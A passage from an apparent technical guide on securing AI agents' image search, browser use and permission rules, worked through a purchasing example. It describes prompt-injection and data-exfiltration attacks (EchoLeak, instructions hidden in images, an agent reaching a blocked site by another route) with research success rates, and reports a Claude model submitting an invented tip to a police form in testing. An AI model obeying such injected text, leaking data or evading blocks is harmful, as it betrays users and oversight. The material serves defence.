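| Finding images from words | The search tool, usually on the provider's servers | The query | The search service |
| Searching with an image | The search tool | The picture and any data stored in its file | The search service |
| Showing a remote image | The user's browser or app | The image's full address, the user's network address and the time | Whoever hosts the image |

### Finding images from words

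In text-to-image search, the model writes a query such as "K-40 pump", as in any web search, and the service returns the addresses of matching pictures, often with captions and links to the pages that contain them. A careless query can leak a bid here too. The results differ from those of a text search because the model may read the pictures and the user's app may load them.

In OpenAI's Responses API, image search is a web search option that is off by default. Developers who turn it on can also limit the number of image results. The API returns image URLs separately from the model's message, so the application can decide what to display. The tool also has domain filters and a cached-only setting, but OpenAI's guide doesn't explain how either affects image results, so developers should test both before relying on them.

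The Claude app has no documented setting that controls image search separately from web search. Anthropic's *Enabling and using web search* explains that image results are part of web search and come from Bing. On Team and Enterprise plans, an owner has to enable web search for the whole workspace, and members can then turn it on or off in each chat.

Google's *Nano Banana image generation* describes image search as a separate search type in the Gemini API, which developers can use with or without ordinary web search. Image search supplies pictures for a model to work from when it generates a new image. Schmid's *Developer Guide* ties the option to one image-generation model. Firebase's guide for app developers, *Grounding with Google Search*, lists retrieving relevant images among the uses of ordinary Google search, so leaving out the image type may not keep all images from the model.

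xAI, which develops the Grok models, documents one switch for finding images and another for inspecting images on web pages. The first switch also adds the images it finds to the model's context. A developer who turned on only the first might wrongly assume that the model would see no images.

Alibaba's Qwen models have the clearest separation between searching from words and searching from a picture. Qwen's *Image search* describes a tool for each. A developer enables the word-based tool by adding it to the request, as Alibaba Cloud's *Text-to-image search* shows, and can leave out the picture-based one.

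### Searching with an image

Suppose the department needs to replace an old pump of unknown model. A buyer photographs it, and the agent searches online for similar pictures. The agent has to send the photograph to the search service, and the photograph may show far more than the pump. A 2-megabyte file holds 16 million bits, while the five-word query in the earlier example could carry about 66. A filter that checks outgoing text for bid prices won't detect a price in the photograph.

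The image may show private information, such as a page of Northgate's bid on the bench behind the pump. The metadata, the descriptive data stored in the image file, may contain more. A phone usually records the time and its own model, and may record the location, which could reveal which factory is replacing its equipment.

The harness should therefore prepare a separate copy for the search:

1. It crops the picture to the pump or its nameplate and covers any serial number the search doesn't need.
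2. It reduces the picture to the smallest size at which the pump is still recognisable.
3. It writes the remaining pixels to a new file without copying the metadata.
4. It shows the buyer this file and the name of the service that would receive it.
5. If the buyer approves, it sends that exact file.

Removing the metadata alone would leave the bid on the bench readable, so the picture also needs cropping. The new file should be made after the cropping because some editing programs keep the old metadata, or even a small preview of the uncropped picture. An ordinary program should do this work so that a misled model can't skip a step.

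Permission to read a picture shouldn't include permission to upload it. The buyer may want the agent to examine a supplier's confidential drawing without sending it to a search company. OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's guides to image search don't describe a separate upload permission. Anthropic suggests using Claude to identify an object "by searching for visual matches", but doesn't explain whether Claude sends the user's photograph to Bing or searches with a description of it. A company should find out which before its staff try this with confidential pictures.

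The agent can often avoid uploading a picture by searching with a description of it instead. The model's provider already has the photograph, but the search service receives only a query such as "cast-iron pump four-bolt flange". A text search may not find an obscure part, but it is a sensible first attempt.

#### Pictures of people

A photograph from a trade fair may show a sales representative beside the pump. Searching with that picture could link the representative's face to a name and employer, which the purchasing department has no reason to look up.

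Google states that its image search for image generation can't be used to search for people. OpenAI's and Anthropic's image search guides include no comparable limit, though their other policies may restrict identifying people. Google's rule wouldn't apply if an agent sent a photograph to another company's search service.

The harness can blur faces before an upload and refuse requests to name the people in a picture. Face detectors miss some faces, so cropping the picture to the pump is more reliable than blurring when nobody is standing in front of the pump.

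### When the answer loads a picture

Chat applications often format answers in Markdown, a simple text format that represents an image by its address. When the application displays the answer, it fetches the image from that address, usually without asking the user. In xAI's example, the answer embeds a rocket photograph from an astronomy magazine's website, so displaying the answer as written would make the reader's device contact that website.

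The agent's controls can miss this request because it isn't a tool call. The model only writes text, and the user's browser or app then contacts the host over its ordinary internet connection. If the model had added Northgate's price to the image's address, the host would receive the price even with the fetch tool turned off. Even if the address is unaltered, the host can still learn that someone at the buyer's company is looking at a particular pump.

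The best-known case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. An outsider could use an email to make Copilot leak an organisation's internal data without the user clicking anything. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the security company Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May, before the public disclosure in June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw and customers didn't need to do anything. The vulnerability record at GCVE (2025) also lists no exploitation.

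Researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, but no one is known to have stolen data with it. Reddy and Gujral nonetheless call it the first real-world exploit of its kind. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, saw it as an extended version of leaks he had already seen in about a dozen products. EchoLeak combined his three conditions for data theft, so fixing one product's filter wouldn't prevent the next case.

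Microsoft has since made Copilot remove embedded images and some links from incoming external content, and has reportedly let organisations restrict its use of outside messages. In June 2026, researchers disclosed another Copilot flaw, CVE-2026-42824, which could leak data after a user clicked a link. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* reports that Microsoft had fixed the flaw and that there were no reports of active exploitation. ThaiCERT advises administrators to reassess which data Copilot may access, since narrower access would limit the damage from a similar flaw.

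### Showing pictures without contacting strangers

An application can replace the direct request to the image's host in several ways:

| Method | What the image's host learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Image proxy | The full address, but not the user's network address | Data hidden in the address still gets out |
| Re-hosted thumbnail | Nothing when the user views it | Making the first copy contacts the host |
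| List of permitted hosts | Everything in the request, if the host is on the list | A permitted host may pass data on |
| Click-to-load | Nothing until the user clicks | The user may not recognise a harmful address |

An image proxy fetches the picture on the user's behalf. This protects the user's location and identity, but the proxy requests whatever address it receives, including any data the model added to the address. The proxy should accept only addresses that came from the search service and check that the model hasn't changed them.

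A re-hosted thumbnail is a small copy of an image on a server that the application's operator trusts, so viewing it sends no request to the original host. The operator should copy the images from the search results before the model chooses among them, because fetching an image at the model's request could send the original host the same data as a direct request. The operator can still see which thumbnails the user views.

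Because OpenAI returns image results in a separate list, the model can refer to a result as "image 2" and the application can insert its stored copy of that image. The model then doesn't need to write an image address. If the application always copies all three results for each pump, the hosts can't learn which one the model chose. The application must also ignore any other remote image in the model's answer, or the model could bypass this design by writing an address there.

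A website can enforce a list of permitted image hosts through its content security policy, which limits where the browser may load content from. Reddy and Gujral recommend a strict policy. The list should exclude hosts that fetch other addresses on request or let strangers see the requests they receive. For the buyer, it should also exclude the bidders' own sites, even though they probably have the best photographs. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is stricter, since it may leave images out of answers altogether.

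With click-to-load, the application shows an empty frame with the host's name and fetches the picture only after the user clicks. This stops data from leaking without a click. It suits an occasional picture better than a table of 40 pumps, where the buyer would probably click every frame without reading the host names.

A search service's terms may limit these choices. Google requires applications that use its image search to link to the page containing each source image, and any displayed image must lead there in a single click. A thumbnail that links to the seller's page could meet this requirement, but clicking it would contact the seller's site.

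### Instructions inside pictures

A photograph can also affect the agent that reads it. An encoder converts small patches of the picture into numerical representations, which enter the model's context alongside the text. The model can then read words on a label or in a caption, including instructions that someone put there for agents. A filter that scans only the page's text will miss this form of prompt injection.

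Models are generally less likely to follow instructions in an image than the same instructions in text. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, gave six models 21 pairs of conflicting instructions, one as text and one as an image. Each model was between 2 and 300 times as likely to follow the text instruction as the image one. The models could follow the image instructions when there was no conflict, so poor reading doesn't explain the difference.

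The researchers turned this into a defence that converts untrusted text into images before the model reads it. They then tested the defence with attacks from automated systems and from seven experts who spent 144 hours on the task. A case counted as a success for the attacker if any of the collected attacks worked:

| Model | Untrusted content as text | The same content as images |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
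| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |

The defence greatly helped some of the weaker models. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the percentages are consistent with a change of one case in 42, which is too small to show a benefit. The defence also offers no protection for a product photograph, because the content is already an image.

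Much of the remaining risk depends on the model and the instruction. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) put harmless test instructions into 191 documents and compared text with page images. Claude Haiku 5.5 followed none of the image instructions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite added an unwanted marker to 47% of its answers and changed the format of 60%, but almost never replaced an answer with the attacker's phrase. The small open model Qwen3-VL-8B replaced 78% of its answers with the phrase but added the marker to only 5%. A test with only one kind of instruction could therefore make either Gemini or Qwen look safe.

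These rates are for fixed instructions. When Liu and colleagues allowed up to eight different attempts, the advantage of images over text on adding markers and changing formats largely disappeared for Qwen and Gemini but remained for GPT-5-nano.

An attacker who designs the whole picture may succeed more often. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) reports success rates of at least 47% in getting GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to produce harmful tool calls, and higher rates for extracting private data from the context. This is consistent with the 11.9% for Opus 4.7 in the table, where the attacker controlled only the words and the defender drew the image. A photograph on a stranger's website is closer to the conditions in *Repeat-After-Me*. However, the harness can still block a harmful tool call after the model produces it. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which these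 results don't cover.

#### What defences achieve

Blurring a picture until the model can't read its text also makes the picture less useful. In Liu and colleagues' tests on Qwen, larger type and higher resolution each raised the success of one attack by more than 25 percentage points. But at the coarsest setting, the quality score for ordinary answers fell from 48.7 to 42.2. A pump's model number is often in small print, so a blurred photograph might hide the detail the buyer needs.

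Masking a suspicious area works only if the harness covers or crops the words in the picture itself, before the encoder processes it. Liu and colleagues found that the encoder spreads an instruction's content into its representation of the rest of the page. When they stopped Qwen from using the part of the representation for the area containing the words, it still followed the instruction almost as often, but it stopped when they blocked the representation of the whole page.

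Detectors have done poorly against attackers who adapt to them. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on Qwen3-VL-8B with harmless-looking pop-ups that led to harmful actions. Adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average, across 10 defences for agents that see only screenshots and 11 for agents that also receive a list of page elements. Fixed attacks succeeded about 90% of the time with no defence, so the result mainly shows that most of these defences did little to help a small, vulnerable model.

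The same researchers retrained one detector on their attack pages, which reduced the attacks' success rate to 0%. But the retrained detector also flagged 39% to 77% of harmless versions of those pop-ups. The 0% applies to the fixed attack pages, not to new attacks adapted to the retrained detector, so it may not last.

Images may not remain safer than text either. When Zhang, Baroian and colleagues trained three open models to follow harmless instructions in images, attacks through images became 13 to 19 percentage points more successful. Developers who train agents to operate computers from screenshots may unintentionally have the same effect. The purchasing department should therefore assume that a photograph can mislead the model, and limit what the model can do after reading one.

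### A permission set for the pump photographs

The department can get its photographs without giving the agent all three operations. The following rules assume that it controls the harness:

| Action | Permission |
|---|---|
| Find images from words | Allow, with only the manufacturer and model number in the query and at most three results per pump |
| Copy the images found | Allow a fixed program to copy every result, before the agent opens the bids |
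| Read the images | Allow only in a separate model session that has no bids and no tools |
| Show images in the table | Allow only the local copies, and block all remote images |
| Open a seller's page | Allow only when the buyer clicks the source link |
| Search with an image | Refuse, unless the buyer approves one cropped copy for one named service |
| Identify people | Refuse |

The separate session can check whether the model number on the nameplate matches the order. It should return only "match", "no match" or "unclear", because a free-text description could carry an instruction from the photograph into the session that holds the bids. A misleading photograph could still cause a false match, so the buyer should check the picture before ordering.

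A developer could build most of this with OpenAI's API, where image search is optional and the application receives the addresses separately. In the Claude app, the nearest documented option is to turn off web search and upload photographs that the buyer has already collected. In either case, the department should check that the search service and the owners of the photographs allow it to keep copies. If they don't, the table can link to the seller's page instead.

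## Browsers that use the user's accounts

Search and fetch tools mostly return what any visitor to a website could see. An agent that operates the user's browser can also read the user's mail, order history and supplier portals, and it can click buttons there. The purchasing agent could sign in to a portal that shows the department's negotiated price for the K-40 pump, and then order one.

### What a browser adds

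Websites recognise returning users by cookies, small pieces of data that the browser stores for a site and sends back with each request. After a user signs in, one cookie identifies the session, and the site treats any request that carries it as coming from that user. An agent working in the same browser doesn't need a password because the browser sends the same cookie with the agent's requests.

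The browser also lets the agent fill in forms, so the agent can leak a bid by typing it into a text box and submitting it to the site. With a fetch tool, the agent can leak a bid only by hiding it in a URL or in its choice of pages. Submitting a form can also place an order, send a message or change a delivery address, and some of these actions are hard to undo.

The company that provides the agent may see the signed-in pages too. *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Judge Smith, 2026) describes how the agent in Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site. The agent may also send relevant browsing history. *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* (Chen, 2026) reports a lawsuit over whether Comet's setting for access to that history works.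 The claim is still an allegation, but a company can check such a setting itself by turning access off and recording what the browser still sends.

### Why the rule that separates websites doesn't restrain an agent

A browser identifies a website by its origin, the combination of scheme, host and port. Under the same-origin policy, a script from one origin generally can't read a page from another. If the buyer has a seller's catalogue open in one tab and webmail in another, scripts on the catalogue page can't read the mail. Chrome reinforces the policy with Site Isolation, which runs different sites in separate processes.

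These protections restrict code that comes from websites. The agent operates the browser as the user does, so it can see both tabs. It can read a bid in the webmail, switch to the seller's site and type the price into a contact form. The same-origin policy does not block this, because no script from one site has read data from the other. A person can also copy text between tabs, but does so by choice, whereas the agent may be following an instruction in the catalogue.

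*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) acknowledges that a compromised agent with no restrictions would effectively bypass Site Isolation. Such an agent would be another of Hardy's confused deputies. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that researchers demonstrated on OpenAI's Operator, an earlier browser agent. Text in a public GitHub issue led Operator to disclose a private email address from another site where the user was signed in.

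The number of possible leaks grows quickly with the number of accounts. If a buyer is signed in to *n* sites and the agent can use all of them, data can leak from any site to any other, which gives *n*(*n* − 1) possible routes, or 380 for 20 sites.

### Chrome's separate permissions to read and to act

Google's design for the Gemini agent in Chrome reduces the number of routes by keeping two sets of origins for each session. The agent may take in content from read-only origins, and may also click and type on read-writable ones. Parker says that a gating function decides which origins are relevant to the task and is never exposed to untrusted web content.

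Suppose the buyer asks the agent to compare a manufacturer's public specifications with a distributor's stock and then order a K-40 from the distributor. The permissions might be:

| Origin | Read? | Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's public site | Yes | No |
| Distributor's ordering site | Yes | Yes |
| Advertisement embedded in the distributor's page | No | No |
| Buyer's webmail | No | No |

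If the agent can read *r* origins and act on *w* of them, typed data can pass between sites by *w*(*r* − 1) routes. Here there is 1 × (2 − 1) = 1 route, from the manufacturer to the distributor, and the manufacturer's specifications are already public. The lists would give much less protection if the agent could read a portal that held Northgate's bid and act on a rival's portal in the same session. The buyer should handle each supplier's portal in a separate session and start each session without notes from the last.

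The browser enforces part of this separation before the model is involved. An advertisement often sits in an iframe, a page embedded in another page, and has its own origin. If that origin isn't on the list, Chrome doesn't send the frame's content to the model, so an instruction in the advertisement can't mislead it. A customer review is harder to exclude because it usually has the same origin as the shop's own text.

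#### How a site joins the list during a task

An agent often can't know at the start which sites it will need. The distributor might, for example, keep its data sheets on another domain. Chrome's design handles this in four steps:

1. The planning model, which reads web pages and chooses actions, proposes to open a page on a new origin.
2. A separate model judges whether the origin is relevant to the user's task.
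3. If the planning model wrote the address itself, a fixed check allows it only if it is a known public address.
4. Chrome adds the origin to the list and opens the page.

The third step resembles OpenAI's check against an index of public addresses. If a page itself sends the browser to a new origin, the separate model checks that move too. The user can also share an open page with the agent. The planning model may use the page's contents, but it needs the gating function's approval to add an origin based on them.

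According to Parker, the first version of this system tracked only the read-writable set, so it didn't yet implement the separate permission to read. Google planned to adjust the design after seeing how it affected real tasks.

The missing distinction between reading and submitting matters even when no attacker is involved. Rijo reports that during testing, before Anthropic ended live access in its evaluations, a Claude model sent an invented tip through a police department's online form. Read-only permission for the site would have prevented this.

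However, Google counts clicking and typing as actions, so an agent with read-only permission couldn't use a catalogue's search box or choose a different pump size from a menu. On many sites, the agent would therefore need permission to act even to check a price. A better rule would allow the search box and block the order button, but the browser would have to identify what each one does.

### The check on each action

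Chrome's design also includes a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which checks whether each action the planning model proposes serves the user's goal. If the critic rejects an action, it sends feedback to the planning model, which tries another plan. After repeated failures, the planning model can return control to the user.

The critic receives only metadata about the proposed action, not unfiltered web content, so text on a hostile page can't reach it directly. If the buyer asked for a pump price and the planning model proposed opening the buyer's bank website, the critic could reject the action without reading either site.

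This isolation also leaves the critic with less information, so it may not be able to tell that a contact form contains a confidential bid or that the pump in the cart is the wrong model. Parker says only that the web can't poison the critic *directly*. If the metadata included text that a misled planning model wrote, the attacker could still have some influence on the critic.

Some actions also require the user's confirmation:

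- **Sensitive sites.** Chrome checks a fixed list before the agent opens certain sites, such as those for banking or medical information.
- **Signing in.** The user must agree before Chrome signs in with a saved password, which the model can't access directly.
- **Consequential actions.** The agent tries to pause before it completes a purchase, makes a payment or sends a message. It may ask the user for permission or have the user take the last step.

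The first two checks are fairly predictable because Chrome can detect a listed site or the use of its own password manager. The third is less certain because it depends on recognising that an action is consequential. For example, a "Submit" button on a small supplier's portal might request a quotation or place a binding order. Parker acknowledges that some cases are unclear and says Google is working on the accuracy of these checks.

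Another model scans every page for prompt injection while the planning model works, and can stop actions based on content it classifies as malicious. Google tests all these layers with automatically generated attack sites and offers up to $20,000 to outsiders who demonstrate a breach of the security boundaries. Parker gives no success rates for these attacks, so it's unclear how much each layer contributes. Even if every model misses an attack, the lists of origins still limit where a misled agent can act.

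### Permission for one site, or no accounts at all

Anthropic's browser extension for Claude uses per-site permission, in which the user decides which websites the agent may work on. OpenAI's browser, Atlas, offers signed-out browsing, in which the agent uses the web without the user's accounts. The two approaches remove different parts of the agent's power:

| What could the agent do? | With permission for one site | Signed out |
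|---|---|---|
| See the department's negotiated price there | Yes | No |
| Order from the department's account there | Yes, unless another control stops it | No |
| Take data from the user's other accounts | No | No |
| Type data from the task into a form | On the permitted site | On any site it can reach |

Signed-out browsing suits the market-price search because the agent needs only public pages. It keeps the agent out of the user's private accounts, but the request can still contain private data, which is one of Willison's three conditions. If the buyer pasted the bids into the conversation, a signed-out agent could type them into a stranger's contact form.

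Per-site permission suits a task on one portal, such as checking the status of an order. But it is very broad, because the user grants everything the account can do on that site, as with an approved domain in a network allowlist. Permission for a webmail site could cover reading one message, deleting the whole mailbox and forwarding every bid to a competitor.

The buyer could combine the approaches by having a signed-out agent collect public prices, then giving a second agent access to the chosen distributor's site and no other. The second agent would need to know only the pump's name and the most the department will pay.

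The chance that a malicious page misleads either kind of agent depends heavily on the model. Meng and colleagues repeated the tests in WASP, a benchmark of prompt injection against browser agents. The attacks succeeded less than 17% of the time against OpenAI's o1 and less than 7% against the other models they tried, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Those models are now old, and the attacks were fixed in advance, so an attacker who adapted might have done better. The July 2026 results, in which newer Claude models withstood all 720 attempts, are a much better guide to current resistance, although a second model was reviewing the agents' actions. Neither set of tests compared Claude's extension with Atlas, so the results don't show which permission scheme is safer.

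### Rules for requests instead of clicks

A rule such as "the agent may spend at most $50" is difficult to apply to clicks. The order button can be anywhere on the screen, and the same position may hold a different button a moment later. Meng and colleagues call this the semantic gap, since the user's rule is about an order but the agent's tool receives only screen coordinates. In their preliminary experiments, an agent blocked from navigating directly to a site reached it by another route.

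CELLMATE applies the rule to the web request that a click produces. No matter how the agent presses the order button, the browser has to send the shop a request to place the order. CELLMATE is a Chrome extension that intercepts these requests, and it works with any browser agent without changes to the agent.

#### The site's map of its functions

The extension needs to know which request places an order. Meng and colleagues propose that each website publish an agent sitemap, which lists the requests that matter for security and describes what they do. For Amazon, part of the map would contain:

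| Type of request | Address | Function |
|---|---|---|
| GET, normally used to read | Shopping-cart page | View the cart |
| POST, normally used to submit | Cart | Change the cart |
| POST | Final step of the checkout | Place the order |

The website's developers, or a third party that users trust, then write policies for these functions. A policy allows a function, denies it or allows it under a condition. For example, the policy for placing an order has a condition with a blank for the maximum price.

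#### A $50 limit, step by step

Suppose the buyer asks the agent to buy a seal for the old pump on Amazon, if the total is no more than $50.

1. A language model reads the request and identifies the website as Amazon. It sees no web pages at this stage, so a hostile page can't influence its choice.
2. The model reads Amazon's list of policies and selects the fewest that will do the job, such as viewing the cart, changing it, and placing an order under a price limit. It fills in the limit as $50.
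3. CELLMATE shows the buyer the selected policies and the $50 figure. The buyer can correct them before approving.
4. The agent finds a seal and goes to the checkout. The extension reads the total from the part of the page that the sitemap identifies, and keeps a copy because the page will be gone by the time the browser sends the order.
5. The agent clicks the order button. The extension recognises the request and compares the saved total with the limit. It lets an order for $47 through and blocks one for $53.

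The agent can't raise the limit itself, even if it concludes from a product review that the user would be happy to pay more. Only the user can change its permissions.

Meng and colleagues point out that this rule limits each order but not the total, so an agent could check out two carts of $49 each and spend $98. CELLMATE can prevent this by counting the order requests and permitting only one.

A count works for a single purchase but can't enforce a budget across several. To enforce a budget, the extension could track the sum *S* of earlier orders and allow a new order of *t* dollars only if *S* + *t* ≤ 50. The agent could then place orders for $20 and $25, but the extension would block a third for $10.

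Timing can also defeat the limit. If the agent changes the quantity from one seal to two and orders immediately, the extension might read the old total before the page updates it. Amazon disables its checkout button until the total has updated. For sites that don't, CELLMATE slows the agent down so that each action can take effect before the next begins. A site could reduce this uncertainty further by including the final total in the order request.

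Even a correct price limit won't stop the agent from buying the wrong seal for $47 or sending it to the wrong address. The site's map should therefore list changing the delivery address as a separate function, and the agent shouldn't have permission to use it for an ordinary purchase.

#### How well the model chooses the policies

Meng and colleagues tested the selection of policies on 209 tasks for shops, travel sites and code-hosting sites. All three models chose exactly the right set in more than 94% of the tasks in each category. Filling in values such as a maximum price was harder. The results for shopping were:

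| Model | Chose the right policies | Also filled in every value correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 144 of 149 | 27 of 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 145 of 149 | 26 of 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 148 of 149 | 31 of 32 |

The second column of results covers only the tasks that needed such values. GPT-5.1 made a mistake in about one in six of those tasks, often by leaving out a quantity that the request only implied. The step where the buyer confirms the policies is therefore important, especially for a number as easy to check as a price.

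Some mistakes gave the agent too little permission, which would interrupt the task, and others gave it too much. In one case, a model confused a wish list with a shopping cart and granted permission to add items to the cart. That mistake alone wouldn't have cost the user any money, since placing an order is a different function.

These tasks also had clearer instructions than many real ones, because the researchers rewrote them to name the website naturally and include realistic conditions. CELLMATE rejects a request such as "buy a pump seal" because it doesn't name a shop. This is a fail-safe default, but it rules out the open-ended shopping that many people would want an agent for.

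#### Whether the enforcement works

To test the blocking, the researchers wrote 12 scripts that tried to carry out an attacker's goals directly on GitLab, a code-hosting site, as a completely compromised agent might. The goals included deleting projects and giving an attacker access to them. The user's task needed permission only to read and write GitLab issues, and CELLMATE blocked all 12 attacks.

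This is good evidence that the extension enforces its rules without relying on the model. It doesn't measure how often CELLMATE would stop attacks in general, because the researchers chose attack goals that the policies prohibited. They also didn't test the $50 limit with such attacks, which would need to include repeated orders, outdated totals and several tabs.

CELLMATE slowed browsing modestly. A series of 11 page visits took 13.93 seconds without CELLMATE and 14.94 seconds with CELLMATE and a sitemap of 100 entries, an increase of about 7%. With 300 entries, the increase was 15%. Users would probably not notice, because an agent usually spends much longer waiting for its model.

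The larger obstacle is getting websites to take part. Meng and colleagues built a map of 51 GitLab functions by hand, using the site's open-source code. They argue that writing a map takes about as much effort as writing documentation for programmers, and that websites have a reason to protect their customers. But a shop that doesn't want agents has little reason to publish a map for them, and a map made by outsiders could go out of date whenever the shop changed its checkout.

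If a map is wrong or incomplete, users have only the protection they had before. For example, if a shop adds a one-click order button and forgets to list its request in the map, the price limit might never apply. CELLMATE also doesn't interpret WebSockets, connections that many sites use for live updates, because their messages often use site-specific formats.

CELLMATE doesn't track where data came from, so an agent with permission to comment on a GitLab issue can put a confidential bid in the comment. The lists of origins in Chrome's design could keep the bid out of that session. The two systems would work well together, with Chrome limiting the sites and CELLMATE limiting the functions within each one.

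### What the website may decide

A website may not accept an agent even if the user has given it permission. The oldest way for site owners to express their wishes is `robots.txt`, a public file that lists which pages automated programs should leave alone, though compliance is voluntary. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic's statement that its general web crawler follows these files and doesn't access pages that require a sign-in. A browser agent works for one person and often needs those pages, so a company's commitment to follow `robots.txt` in its crawler doesn't determine what its browser agent may do.

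Websites can also check the user-agent string, a short text that a program sends with each request to identify itself. If an agent used a distinctive string, a shop could admit, restrict or block it. However, a program can send any string, so an honest developer risks being blocked while a less honest one gets through. A digital signature would make it harder to impersonate an approved agent, but it wouldn't expose an agent that presents itself as an ordinary browser.

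#### Amazon's case against Perplexity

This problem is at the centre of Amazon's dispute with Perplexity. Amazon told Perplexity before and after Comet's release that the browser's agent wasn't allowed to use its store. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would show when a user had activated the agent. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of Amazon's store while the case continued, but the appeals court suspended that order.

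On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the order. Writing for the court, Judge Smith reasoned that Perplexity probably hadn't "accessed" Amazon's computers, which both laws require for a violation. The user had accessed them, using the agent as a tool. Perplexity's servers received screenshots and sent instructions to the user's computer, but never communicated with Amazon's servers.

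Amazon had argued that Perplexity should be responsible for the agent's actions because the agent acts with more autonomy than an ordinary browser. Smith was wary of reading a criminal law that broadly, partly because Amazon's interpretation could also make it a crime for users to use the agent. He left open whether a company might exercise enough control over its agent to be responsible for the agent's actions.

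The ruling doesn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, and it leaves Amazon free to regulate its customers' use of agents through its terms of service. The court also found Amazon's evidence of security risks limited. Only one of the risks Amazon's expert identified involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. This finding concerns the evidence in one case and doesn't show that signed-in agents are safe.

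MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on September 10. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21, which now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The case is still open, but the order against Comet is no longer in force.

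Amazon had also just begun to block Muse, an agent from Meta, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the sites Muse could use. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says it keeps passwords and payment methods in secure storage, where Muse can't see them. These statements don't necessarily conflict, because a system can store a password and use it without showing it to the model.

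Amazon's notice to people who tried to shop with Muse relied on the terms that customers accept when they use the store. A purchasing department has likewise agreed to terms for its accounts on suppliers' portals. It should ask each supplier whether agents may use the portal, and request a separate agent account with a low spending limit. The supplier could then recognise the agent's orders without relying on a user-agent string, and its server would enforce the limit even if every control in the buyer's browser failed.

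## How permission rules are written

A price limit on one shop and a list of domains for a fetch tool are both permission rules. Products differ in how precisely a rule can match a tool call and in what happens when no rule matches.

### The parts of a rule

A complete rule has six parts:

| Part | Example for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| Agent | The one that collects market prices |
| Tool | Fetch |
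| Arguments | An address that a search returned |
| Destination | Any site that doesn't belong to a bidder |
| Duration | Until the comparison is finished |
| Result | Allow |

Few products let users set all six, and leaving one out usually makes the rule broader. In Claude Code, `WebFetch(domain:example.com)` covers fetches from one host, while `WebFetch` alone covers every fetch.

Permission rules have limited control over the arguments in a tool call. According to Anthropic, a rule that refuses a call or sends it for approval can match most individual arguments of a built-in tool. Rules that allow a call can't use this form, because one acceptable argument doesn't make the whole call safe. A rule that refuses a call based on an argument also has no effect if the model leaves that argument out. For example, if a search tool used live results by default, a rule refusing calls with the source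 set to "live" would miss calls that didn't specify a source, and those calls would still return live results.

Zed lets the user grant sandbox access for one action, for the rest of a conversation or permanently. In Claude Code, approval of file edits lasts at most until the session ends, but "don't ask again" for a website carries over to later sessions in the same project. A buyer who chooses "don't ask again" for a seller's site during one comparison has therefore also approved it for later comparisons in that project, including any in which that seller may be bidding.

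### When no rule matches, or several do

The fail-safe choice is to refuse any call that no rule matches. Many products ask the user instead, and some behave differently depending on whether a setting is missing or empty. The table compares two kinds of session in Claude Desktop with another provider, which Anthropic documents, with the agent workflows in GitHub Next's *Network Permissions*, from GitHub's research group:

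| System | Setting missing | List empty |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch tool in Cowork | Refuses every fetch | Refuses every fetch |
| Shell in a Code session, configured only by a local file | Usually no limit on hosts | No hosts, where the sandbox runs |
| GitHub's agent workflows | A standard list of development sites | No network |

An administrator who wants no network access should therefore write an empty list and not rely on leaving the setting out.

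When several rules match, Claude Code checks refusals first, then rules that require approval, then rules that allow. It applies the first match, even if another matching rule is narrower. A refusal therefore always overrides the other rules, as in Codex's network rules. The drawback is that making an exception means rewriting the refusal.

### Removing a tool, refusing a call and blocking its effect

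These are separate controls, and each misses something:

| Control | What it does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the tool | The model never sees the tool and can't request it | Other tools that can do the same thing |
| Refuse the call | The harness compares the request with its rules | Effects that the request doesn't reveal |
| Block the effect | The sandbox stops the file or network operation | Tools that run outside the sandbox |

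If the department blocks Claude Code's fetch tool entirely, the tool disappears from the model's context, but the model can still download a page with a shell command. The department could block that command too, but commands can easily slip past rules that match their text, as in Zed's Git example. Blocking the download therefore requires a sandbox with no network access. The search tool still needs its own rule.

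Permission rules can also change what the sandbox allows. In Claude Code, a fetch tool rule that allows a particular domain also adds that domain to the sandbox's network allowlist, so scripts can send data there. A plain `WebFetch` rule allows fetches from any domain but doesn't change the sandbox's allowlist. Someone who wanted the agent only to read a seller's pages might not expect the domain rule to let shell commands connect to the site too.

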